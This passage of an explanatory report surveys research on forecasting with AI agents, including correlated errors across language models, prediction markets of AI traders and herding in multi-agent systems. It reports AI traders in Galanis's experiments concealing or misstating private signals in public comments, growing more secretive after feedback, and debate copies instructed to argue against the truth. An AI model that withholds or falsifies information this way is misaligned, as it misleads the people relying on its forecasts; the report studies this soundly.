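| Exaggerating to win a prize | Pay all forecasters for their own proper scores, whatever the others score | Any outside reward for coming first |
| Shading to look well informed | Pay for proper scores over many questions, and keep forecasts unattributed | Any reputation that matters more than the pay |
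| Waiting or bluffing in a market | Allow one trade each, or pay less for later trades | With one trade each, people can't react to later prices |
| Hiding evidence from rivals | Pay everyone for the group's final forecast | Little reason for any one member to work hard |
| Hedging one task against another | Pay for one task, chosen at random afterwards | Weaker rewards for each task |
| Avoiding risk | Pay in chances of winning a fixed prize | A rule that people may find hard to follow |

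The calculation at the start of this section assumes that traders care only about expected earnings, but a trader who dislikes risk would stop short of .75. The rule in the last row, one of several for eliciting beliefs that Healy (2026) lists in *ExpEcon Methods*, addresses this problem. None of these rules deals with people who profit from the decision that the forecast will influence.

### Does asking for forecasts change a market?

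A sponsor might run a market and also ask the traders for forecasts. Vernon Smith, who pioneered experiments on asset bubbles, suspected early on that asking affected trading, and stopped doing it. Hanaki, Akiyama and Ishikawa (2017) tested this in *Effects of eliciting long-run price forecasts on market dynamics*, with 288 people in groups of six. Each group traded an asset that paid a fixed dividend in each of ten periods, so anyone could calculate what it was worth. In three of the four versions of the experiment, traders also forecast the price for every remaining period before placing orders. Each group played the market three times.

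| What earned money | Average mispricing, first time | Average mispricing, third time |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, with no forecasts | 22.6% | 3.5% |
| Trading or forecasting, chosen at random afterwards | 18.6% | 6.3% |
| Trading, with a small bonus for accurate forecasts | 34.6% | 7.3% |
| Both, equally | 51.7% | 21.1% |

Asking for forecasts made no significant difference when participants were paid for only one task, forecasting or trading. When they were paid for both, prices strayed further from the asset's value. Hanaki and colleagues think the second source of income led people to take more risks in trading. This fits with their finding that people paid for both tasks offered more for the asset than others who forecast the same price. The amount of trading didn't change significantly in any version.

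Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2015), in *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and -Optimise Experiments*, varied the task in 24 markets of six people, each lasting 50 rounds. Some people only forecast the price, and a computer turned their forecasts into trades. Others only traded, and a third group did both, with a coin flip at the end deciding which task earned money. On average, prices strayed from the asset's value by 9.5% when people only forecast, 24.7% when they only traded and 36.0% when they did both. The difference between the last two figures isn't significant (p = 0.75), so it isn't good evidence that asking traders for forecasts made prices less accurate. It depends on one market with a very large bubble, without which the third average would be 23.9%. People did find trading harder than forecasting, and most of those who did both failed to trade the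 amount that their own forecasts implied.

An elicited forecast is an announcement only if someone publishes it. Participants in the experiment by Bao and colleagues never saw one another's forecasts or trades, and neither experiment compared published forecasts with private ones. The results concern the effect of asking participants for forecasts and paying them, which a sponsor can make nearly harmless by paying for one randomly chosen task. They don't show what would happen if all traders could read one another's forecasts before placing orders.

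## How much independent information do several AI agents have?

The traders and poll members in the last section could learn from one another because the experimenters had given them different evidence. Copies of one AI model that read the same documents may have almost nothing to learn from one another, because they tend to reach the same answers and make the same mistakes even without seeing one another's forecasts. So a designer needs to know how many independent opinions the group starts with before deciding whether agents should announce their forecasts.

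### Counting effective forecasters

Suppose ten agents estimate the same quantity, and each has an expected squared error of 100. Of that, 70 comes from a mistake that all ten share, and 30 comes from errors that are independent across agents. Averaging the ten estimates cuts the 30 to 3, because independent errors largely cancel, but leaves the shared 70 unchanged. The average therefore has an expected squared error of 73, so the ten agents are equivalent to 100/73, or about 1.4, agents whose errors are fully independent.

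The correlation between any two agents' errors, ρ, is .70 in this example, which is the shared part of the error divided by the total. In general, if *N* agents' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/*N*. The average of *M* independent agents would have variance σ²/*M*. Setting these equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of forecasters:

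**effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)**

As *N* grows, the agents' separate errors average away and the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

| Agents | ρ = .20 | ρ = .40 | ρ = .70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Two agents with a correlation of .40 provide the same amount of independent information as an unlimited number with a correlation of .70. Survey statisticians have long used the formula behind this comparison, because people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

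The formula applies to a simple average of equally accurate agents. It leaves out any bias that is the same on every question, such as consistently overestimating how likely events are, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean.

### Ten copies of one model in a market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built markets from copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds under a market scoring rule. Each copy saw the current price, picked an answer and stated its confidence. A fixed rule then placed the bet. If the copy's confidence exceeded the price of its answer, it spent a share of its money equal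 to the difference, so a copy 90% confident in an answer priced at .60 spent 30%. Each copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions.

The errors of two honest copies had a correlation of .70, so ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. On most questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. Larger markets were no more accurate than smaller ones.

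| Copies trading | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with no market | 70.2% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.5 |

The paper's main comparison uses another set of ten-copy markets, which were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. But the margin of error on the 67.6% was 5.2 points, and a third set of ten-copy markets was right 70.4% of the time. The markets were no better than one copy, and there is no good evidence that they were worse.

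Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate, in which the copies read one another's answers and reasons and then answered again. Some copies had instructions to work out the truth and argue or bet against it. With one such copy among ten, debate scored 74.0% and the market 67.6%. With nine, debate fell to 44.0% while the market scored 59.6%, perhaps because a trader needs money to move a price, whereas a misleading argument costs nothing. The comparison for mostly honest groups is shaky, because the paper also gives the 67.6% as the result for a wholly honest market. And in a separate test of whether a single copy could improve by revising its own work, its first answers were right 76.4% of the time, more than the debate achieved. (Revising made them worse.)

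### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers often finish training a model with preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the kind that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between copies of a model before and after this step.

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
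|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | .56 | .80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | .47 | .75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion | .18 | .64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The increase appears in all three comparisons, and the two Princeton models differ only in this training step, so the training very probably caused it. The size of the Princeton increase is less reliable, because a model that is right 54.3% of the time on two-option questions is close to guessing, and random guesses don't correlate.

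A higher correlation between copies' errors reduces the value of running more copies. Suppose each copy of a model independently has a 40% chance of getting any question wrong. The copies' errors are uncorrelated, so a majority vote among many copies would almost always be right. If every copy of another model gets the same 40% of questions wrong, the correlation is 1 and extra copies are useless. Preference training seems to move models towards the second kind, but it also made a single copy more accurate, by ten points for the larger Tulu model. The measured correlations are all between copies of one model, so they do not show that the training makes models from different developers more alike.

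Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, has a similar effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between Llama copies from .85 to .54 and hardly changed accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to .21 and ten copies were equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters, but each copy was right only 61.9% of the time. Making agents less accurate can therefore raise the effective number of forecasters.

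Giving the ten traders different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut the correlation between their errors from .60 to .44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, well within the margin of error. Different temperatures lowered the correlation by about as much, but accuracy fell to 66.0%. Using different model families lowered the correlation most, to .40 between copies of different models, compared with .68 between copies of the same one. At .40, ten agents would provide about as much information as 2.2 independent agents.

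These results come mostly from models with about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. TruthfulQA probably exaggerates the correlation, since its questions are meant to catch mistakes that models learn from the same human writing. The betting rule is also crude. The copies stated confidence of 90% to 100% regardless of their accuracy, and none tried to maximize profit or infer what other traders knew.

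### Do different models make different mistakes?

Larger studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to small models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random picks. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from faulty answer keys, which mark two models wrong for giving the same right answer. These percentages aren't correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number.

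Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to .46. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on such questions. But the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with people.

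Average correlations can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and notes that no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on a question they all get wrong. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, pairwise correlations understated how often all the models were wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

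In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro separately to forecast 568 resolved questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of .77, so the three together provide as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of a yes on average.

That .77 doesn't by itself show that the forecasters share information, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster of an event faces the same outcome. Suppose two agents start at even odds and each has a separate report that is right 70% of the time, so each forecasts 70% or 30%. If they only vote yes or no, their mistakes are uncorrelated. Yet the errors in their probabilities have a correlation of .84, because the outcome pushes both errors in the same direction. By this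 measure the two agents count as 1.1 forecasters, and a plain average of their forecasts does gain little, lowering the Brier score only from .21 to .19. But their reports are independent given the outcome, and either agent would learn a lot from the other's. A better test of whether forecasters have separate information is to compute the correlation between their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In this example it is zero for both groups.

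Averaging repeated forecasts from one strong model improves accuracy only a little. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten separate forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from .152 to .142. If the forecasts' errors were independent apart from an error common to all of them, averaging an unlimited number would lower the score only to about .141.

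Adding a model whose forecasts differ from the others' can improve collective accuracy more than adding a model that is more accurate by itself. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mixture used four models. Removing Grok 4 reduced accuracy far more than removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because its forecasts were the least like the others', even though it ranked only third by itself. They chose and scored the mixture on the same questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

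Stock picks show a more extreme pattern. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily recommendations on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, each asked separately, between February and November 2026. When all three recommended either buying or selling a stock, all three said buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of .96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy.

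Models that always recommend buying are almost necessarily right or wrong together. Zhang's sample also probably overstates how alike the models were. It includes only the 189 cases in which all three gave a recommendation, although Claude gave 1,109, and it excludes cases in which a model recommended holding. Of all their recommendations, 27.5% of DeepSeek's and 1.8% of Claude's were to sell. The data come from one person's records of mostly technology stocks, and the periods over which Zhang scored the recommendations overlap.

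Diversity has to be large to matter much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, if they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

***p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of .36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to .26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the drop from .36 to .26 when they paired open models from different families instead of the same family. In their data, this change lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading the models' verdicts and raised them slightly under another.

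### Correlation before and after agents communicate

Shared training and evidence can correlate agents' errors before the agents exchange anything, and seeing one another's forecasts can correlate them further. The ρ of .70 in Begin and colleagues' main result mixes these two effects because it was measured only among agents who could see a market price. Copies of Llama that answered separately had a correlation of .59, and those in wholly honest markets had between .60 and .68. So most of the correlation existed before anybody traded, and differences between the experiments could account for the rest.

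To measure how correlated agents' errors are before they announce forecasts, a designer can have each agent answer many resolved questions alone, several times each. The repeated answers separate the errors a model always makes from those that change between runs. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did this with 15 open models and 529 questions about quantities that can only be roughly estimated. In the typical model, 91% of the variance in error was common to all its answers to a question. Only the remaining 9% was independent between copies, so a team of 30 copies reduced the error by just 1.7%.

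To measure what communication adds, a study needs the same agents' separate answers for comparison and a control group whose members revise without seeing anyone else's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič had both. In their main experiment, copies of a model answered alone and then revised twice after seeing their teammates' answers. The spread within teams fell by 93%, while the shared error changed by less than 1%. In a second experiment, copies that revised alone improved about as much as copies that saw one another's answers, but their answers spread further apart. So seeing other answers made the copies agree, and the small gain in accuracy came from the extra attempts. Some copies saw garbled versions of their teammates' numbers because of a software fault, but leaving out the affected teams didn't change this result. The models were small and ran with extended reasoning switched off.

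A higher correlation after communication doesn't show whether the group got better or worse. The ten agents from the start of this section could end up in any of these positions:

| What the ten agents do | ρ afterwards | Expected squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .70 | 73 |
| All move to the average | 1 | 73 |
| All copy one agent, chosen at random | 1 | 100 |
| Share a document that halves the squared error from the common mistake, then move to the average | 1 | 38 |

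The effective number of agents falls to 1 in all three cases where they communicate, but the group's error stays the same in one case, rises in another and nearly halves in the third.

Most of these experiments gave every agent the same question and evidence, so they show how little copies of a model can add to one another when they have read the same things, but not how much copies with different documents could add. Li and colleagues' agents started with very different forecasts on the Putin question because they had read different news. A designer who plans to divide the evidence among agents should measure how correlated the agents are when it is divided that way.

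## Do AI traders pool private information, and do public comments help?

A fair test of announcements has to give each agent evidence that the others lack. In Galanis's experiment, AI traders each have such evidence, and they can post public comments in half of the markets. According to economic theory, the comments should change nothing, because trading alone should reveal everything the traders know.

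### Why trading should be enough

A trader who expects to trade again can profit by waiting or bluffing, as Alice could in the product-launch example. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that for a broad class of questions these tactics delay the pooling of evidence but do not prevent it. In every equilibrium, the price converges to the full-information forecast as the end of trading approaches.

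The theorem covers questions whose securities are separable. A security is not separable if, for some starting probabilities, every trader makes the same forecast whatever they privately learn, even though that forecast differs from the true answer. In that case, nobody has a reason to move the price away from that forecast. The two coins are an example, since both people always forecast 50%.

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) gives a more realistic example. An analyst in Washington knows whether a candidate's result in the Iowa caucuses will match the result of the general election. A caucus-goer knows whether the candidate will win Iowa. Together they know whether the candidate will win the election, but each alone forecasts 50%, so the price in a market on the election stays at .50. The paper proposes adding a second security that pays if the candidate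 wins Iowa. The caucus-goer trades it, and the analyst reads its price and then trades on the election. An honest public comment about Iowa would give the analyst the same information.

Ostrovsky also gives a test for separability from earlier work by DeMarzo and Skiadas. A yes-or-no security is separable if each signal a trader might receive can be assigned a number of votes, positive or negative, so that the votes for the signals received add up to a positive total whenever the answer is yes and a negative total whenever it is no. For the two coins, the total would have to be positive for two heads and for two tails, and negative for both mixed results. But two heads and two tails together use each of the four votes once, and so do the two mixed results, so the two sums are equal and can't have opposite signs.

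The argument for the theorem considers an outsider who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while both answers still seem possible, separability means that some trader might hold evidence that points away from the price. That trader could profit by moving the price, and late in the market this profit would be larger than anything left to gain by waiting. A profit-maximizing trader would do so, which means the market could not have settled there. The same reasoning applies whatever the traders have said in public, which is why Galanis predicted that comments would not affect the final price.

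The theorem assumes traders who share a prior, reason perfectly and know one another's strategies. It also assumes infinitely many rounds of trading, while Galanis's markets had at most nine. That difference probably matters little, because in these markets three honest trades are enough, and a trader has no reason to be dishonest on its last trade.

### Three traders, three facts

Traders in every market forecast whether a company's quarterly profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on whether its sales passed 1 million in countries A, B and C, with an independent 50% chance in each. The traders know the rule linking sales to profits, and they know which countries each of the others has information about. They trade in a fixed order. The predicted prices below assume that each trader posts an honest forecast based on its own facts and the earlier prices.

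| Version | The answer is yes if sales passed in | Each trader knows about | Where sales passed | Answer | Predicted prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries | One country | A, B and C | Yes | .75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three | One country | A and B | No | .25, .5, 0 |
| Hard | All three | One country | A, B and C | Yes | .25, .5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two | The two countries the others share with it | A, B and C | No | .5, .5, 0 |

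In the easy version, the first trader knows that sales passed in A, so the answer is yes unless they failed in both B and C. That makes the probability .75. If sales had failed in A, it would have been .25, so everyone can infer A's result from a price of .75. The second trader knows that sales passed in B and moves the price to 1.

In the hard version, the first trader knows that sales passed in A but not whether they passed in B and C, so it posts .25. The second trader can infer the result in A, because the price would otherwise be 0. It also knows that sales passed in B, so it posts .5. The third trader infers the results in A and B from the two prices, knows that sales passed in C, and posts 1.

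The hard version also requires the traders to read prices more precisely. The markets start at .3, .5 or .7. In the easy version, the first trader should buy on good news and sell on bad news from any of these prices, so the direction of the trade reveals the news. In the hard version, the first trader should always sell, and only the price where it stops, .25 or 0, reveals its news, so a trader that sells too much hides its evidence.

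In the very hard version, the first trader knows about B and C, the second about A and C, and the third about A and B. The first sees that sales passed in both B and C, so the answer is yes only if they failed in A, and it posts .5. It would have posted 0 if sales had failed in both, so everyone can rule that out. The second sees that sales passed in A and C, and also posts .5. If sales had passed in A but failed in C, it would have known from the first price that they passed in B, and posted 1. If they had failed in both A and C, it would have posted 0. So the second .5 reveals that sales passed in C. The third already knows that they passed in A and B, so it moves the price to 0.

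This is a version of an old puzzle about three girls in red hats. Each sees the other two hats but not her own, and a teacher says that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she doesn't know the color of her hat, and the second says the same. The third then concludes that her own hat is red. If it were white, the second girl would have known that hers was red, because the first would have known her own color if she had seen two white hats. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle in separate sessions, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognized it while trading.

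Even this version passes the voting test. A trader who sees two successes gets −1 vote, one who sees two failures gets −10, and one who sees one of each gets 4. The votes total 7 if sales passed in exactly two countries, −3 if they passed in all three, −2 if in one and −30 if in none. The theorem therefore predicts a correct final price in all four versions.

Galanis tested eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8 billion). Eight teams had three copies of one model, and four teams mixed models. Each agent started with £1,000 and traded under a logarithmic market scoring rule. At every turn, its prompt contained the trades and comments so far, its own earlier private notes, and a list of how trades of different sizes would move the price. The markets lasted three, six or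 nine rounds. Galanis instructed agents to maximize their profit either in the current round or over the whole market. Running every team under every combination of conditions produced 1,728 markets, and a coding error added 44 more.

### How close the prices came

| Version | Median probability on the correct answer | Final price within .1 of the truth | Within .1 of .5 | More than .9 from the truth |
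|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Hard | .73 | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Very hard | .50 | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |

The typical market got the two easier versions right and was no better than a coin toss in the very hard one. The medium version is a weak test of pooling, though, because its last trader knows that sales failed in C, which is enough to determine the answer without the others' information. Still, 15% of these markets ended almost completely wrong, which suggests that some agents couldn't act even on their own evidence.

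Success in the hard version is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Galanis used only one set of facts for each version. The answer was yes in every hard market and no in every very hard one. Weaker teams' prices drifted towards .75 in both. An agent that simply buys on good news would look fairly skilled in the hard version and very unskilled in the very hard one. Stronger teams' prices followed the predictions in the easier versions and stayed near .5 in the hard and very hard ones.

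Galanis compares these limits to those of people, citing an estimate that 93% of people are rational in the simplest sense but only 22% can reason through four levels of what others think. The comparison is loose because no people traded in these markets.

Lengthening the market, changing its starting price and telling agents to plan ahead made no detectable difference on average. Teams of more capable models had much lower average errors, mainly because fewer of their markets ended completely wrong.

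### How large an effect could the test have missed?

Galanis's main measure is log error, the log loss of the final price. Average log error was about 0.38 lower in markets with comments, but the standard error was 0.64, so the difference is well within chance. The estimated effect is listed as −0.191, with a standard error of 0.319, because it is measured from the midpoint between markets with and without comments and is therefore half the difference.

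The average log error was 5.18, but the median was only 0.09. About 14% of markets had errors above 20, and they account for most of the average, so it mainly reflects how many markets ended completely wrong. Galanis caps the error at 34.5, the score for giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand trillion. Three traders with £1,000 each didn't have enough money to push the price that far, so errors at the cap probably come from prices that the trading platform rounded to 0 or 1.

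Galanis simulated the experiment with added effects of different sizes to see what it could detect. It would detect an effect of about 0.8 (a gap of about 1.6 between markets with and without comments) four times in five. To produce that gap only by preventing completely wrong markets, comments would have to cut the share of such markets from 14% to about 9%. If comments helped only in the hard and very hard versions, they would have to cut the share there from about 20% to 11%. Galanis calls the null result informative, and it does make a very large benefit unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller, useful one.

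The measure is even less sensitive to the improvement that comments seem most likely to bring. In the very hard version, the most common failure was a price near .5, which has a log error of only 0.69. If comments had moved half of those markets from .5 to the correct answer, the average error across the whole experiment would have fallen by less than 0.1, far below what the test could detect.

Galanis's analysis of the median market doesn't fill this gap. It can detect tiny effects, but it estimates one effect of comments across all four versions, and in two of them the typical market had almost no error to remove. Galanis acknowledges that the test's precision is partly mechanical, and estimates the effects the test could detect in each version for strategic instructions and starting prices, but not for comments. The most useful comparison would be the share of very hard markets that ended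 near the truth with and without comments.

### What the agents kept to themselves

Every agent wrote a private justification for its trade, and in markets with comments it also wrote a public one. The private messages averaged 83.5 words and the public ones 40. Even a short comment such as "sales passed in A" can reveal everything a trader knows, so Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public comment revealed the agent's private signal, withheld it or lied about it.

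Agents concealed more in the harder versions. The odds of a less truthful comment were about 2.5 times as high in the hard version as in the easy one, and 3.9 times as high in the very hard one. Yet a single honest comment would help most in the very hard version, because each trader there lacks only one fact and both of the others know it.

One published transcript, from an easy market that started at .50, shows how vague the comments could be. The first trader knew that sales had passed in A and correctly put the probability at .75. It should have bought about 110 shares, enough to move the price to .75, but it bought 534 and took the price to .995, which it privately described as "still below my true belief". By its own estimate of the probability, this trade would lose £65 on average, while stopping at .75 would have earned £13. In public it said only that its analysis pointed to a higher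 probability. The other two traders each bought 500 shares at a price of about 1 and posted equally vague comments.

When the first trader's turn came again, it still estimated the probability at .75. It wrote in its private note that the others might have had good news or might have been following its own large purchase. It couldn't tell which, because it had pushed the price so high that later trades hardly moved it. If either of the others had stated its fact, the trader would have known the answer. Across the whole experiment, traders lost an average of £46 each, whereas perfect reasoners would have gained £25. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit.

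The agents disclosed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end. A trader that understood its position would disclose when making its own last trade, since it has no use for the information afterwards. In a six-round market, the first trader's last turn is round 4 and the second's is round 5, but disclosure rose only weakly in round 4 and not detectably in round 5. In nine-round markets, disclosure jumped in round 6, although the trader in that round would trade again in round 9. Galanis suspects that the agents were reacting to the numbers 3, 6 and 9, which appeared in their prompts as possible market lengths. The third trader always moves in those rounds, so something about its position could also be the cause. Disclosures in a market's last round came too late for anyone to use.

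In a second wave of 1,728 markets, the agents were told what Galanis had found in the first, including that comments had no effect on accuracy. An April 2026 draft of the paper concluded that this feedback made prices significantly less accurate. The later version, which allows for similarities between markets run by the same team, finds no significant effect on accuracy. The feedback did make the agents more secretive. The gap between private and public messages grew by about 15 words, and the odds of a less truthful comment more than doubled.

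### Stronger models hedge more

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three single-model teams and one mixed team. The table shows the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | January, all 12 teams | January, four most capable teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
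| Hard | 44.0% | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models improved clearly in the easier versions, where none of their markets ended almost completely wrong. The differences between the last two columns in the hard and very hard versions could easily be due to chance, since each percentage is based on 144 markets. In the very hard version, the type of failure changed. The share of markets that ended almost completely wrong fell from 30.3% among all the January teams to 10.4% in April, while the share that ended near .5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. The stronger models pushed the price in the wrong direction less often, but they didn't work out the answer more often. This makes traders less likely to lose money, but a price of .5 doesn't help someone who wants a forecast.

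### Markets where everyone can calculate the value

AI traders do better when they don't have to infer anything from one another. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested them in a laboratory market that often produces bubbles when people trade in it. The traders could hold cash or an asset. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and the asset paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. The average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14, and the experimenters bought the asset back for 14 after 30 periods, so it was worth 14 throughout. Twenty copies of one model traded in each market, with three markets per model. The distances below are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report.

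| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Price stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Price stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Price fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Price kept rising |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Two markets near 14, one bubble |
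| People, average price over 19 markets | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

Even the worst model kept the price much closer to 14 than people did. Henning and colleagues call the models' general approach "textbook-rational", although only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o consistently fit that description. All these models are now old. *Machine Spirits* (2026) uses a related design in which six agents forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds, and their forecasts determine the price. According to Galanis, its results ranged from agreement on the true value to speculative bubbles, with more advanced models exploiting weaker ones.

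These markets contain no private signals, so they can't show whether prices pool information. They test whether agents will trade on a value that each could work out alone. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* gives its GPT-5.2 traders private signals and varies how long they must wait to be paid. When the wait rose from four days to two years, the share of their wealth they put into the market fell from 75% to 17%, because the money could earn more elsewhere. Yet the longer wait added only 0.7 percentage points of bias to the price, so a market can stay fairly accurate with little money in it.

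### Did the theory succeed?

Galanis predicted that comments wouldn't matter because prices would already reflect everything the traders know, and comments had no detectable effect. But in the hard and very hard versions, prices plainly didn't reflect everything the traders knew, so the null result there can't count as a success for the theory. In the medium version, the last trader already knew the answer, so comments had little to add. The result fits the theory's explanation reasonably well only in the easy version, and even there nearly a third of the January markets missed the truth by more than .1.

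Comments might have failed because the agents disclosed too little or because the others couldn't use what they disclosed. The first explanation has better support. Agents concealed the most in the version where disclosure would have helped most, and part of what they revealed came too late. They also had a motive for secrecy, because the market paid each of them for its own improvements to the price. The second explanation seems less likely when comments are plain statements of fact. Working out from two prices of .5 that sales passed in C is hard, but a trader that reads "sales passed in C" only has to count the countries. Honest comments would make Galanis's problem more like Henning and colleagues' market, where every trader can calculate the value.

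A direct test would have the software publish each trader's true signal, and compare the final prices with those from markets with voluntary comments and with none. Correct prices would mean that the agents had failed because they didn't share their signals, while prices near .5 would mean that they couldn't use even plain evidence. The April draft treated the result as a sign that prediction markets could scale to billions of AI agents that never talk to one another. That conclusion is premature, because the experiment tested only comments that competing traders were free to leave empty. It didn't test agents with a shared goal and instructions to report what they know.

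## Do AI agents copy one another's choices?

Galanis's traders often failed to learn from one another's trades. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and rely so heavily on other agents' choices that they nearly ignore their own judgment. In one recent experiment, language models followed earlier choices much more than people do. In another, they mostly ignored earlier choices, even when following them would have helped.

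### Choosing songs after others have chosen

The first result comes from a new version of Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They divided participants among separate copies of the market, called worlds, each offering the same 48 songs. People in an independent world saw only the songs, while people in eight influence worlds also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately, so if a song was a hit in one influence world and a flop in another, the song itself couldn't be the reason.

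In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared on a grid in random order. In the second, the influence worlds listed them from most to least downloaded. Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the ranked list strengthened both effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

People didn't follow the counts indefinitely, though. Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered. Van de Rijt's later reanalysis of the original data also found that popularity moved closer to people's independent preferences as downloads accumulated.

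Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt the experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each world contained copies of a single model, with personas that varied in age, gender, country and taste in music. An agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In the influence worlds, the agent also saw the current recommendation counts at both stages, and its own recommendations were added before the next agent's turn. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. Eight of the influence worlds showed the songs in random order (weak influence), and eight showed them in a ranked list (strong influence).

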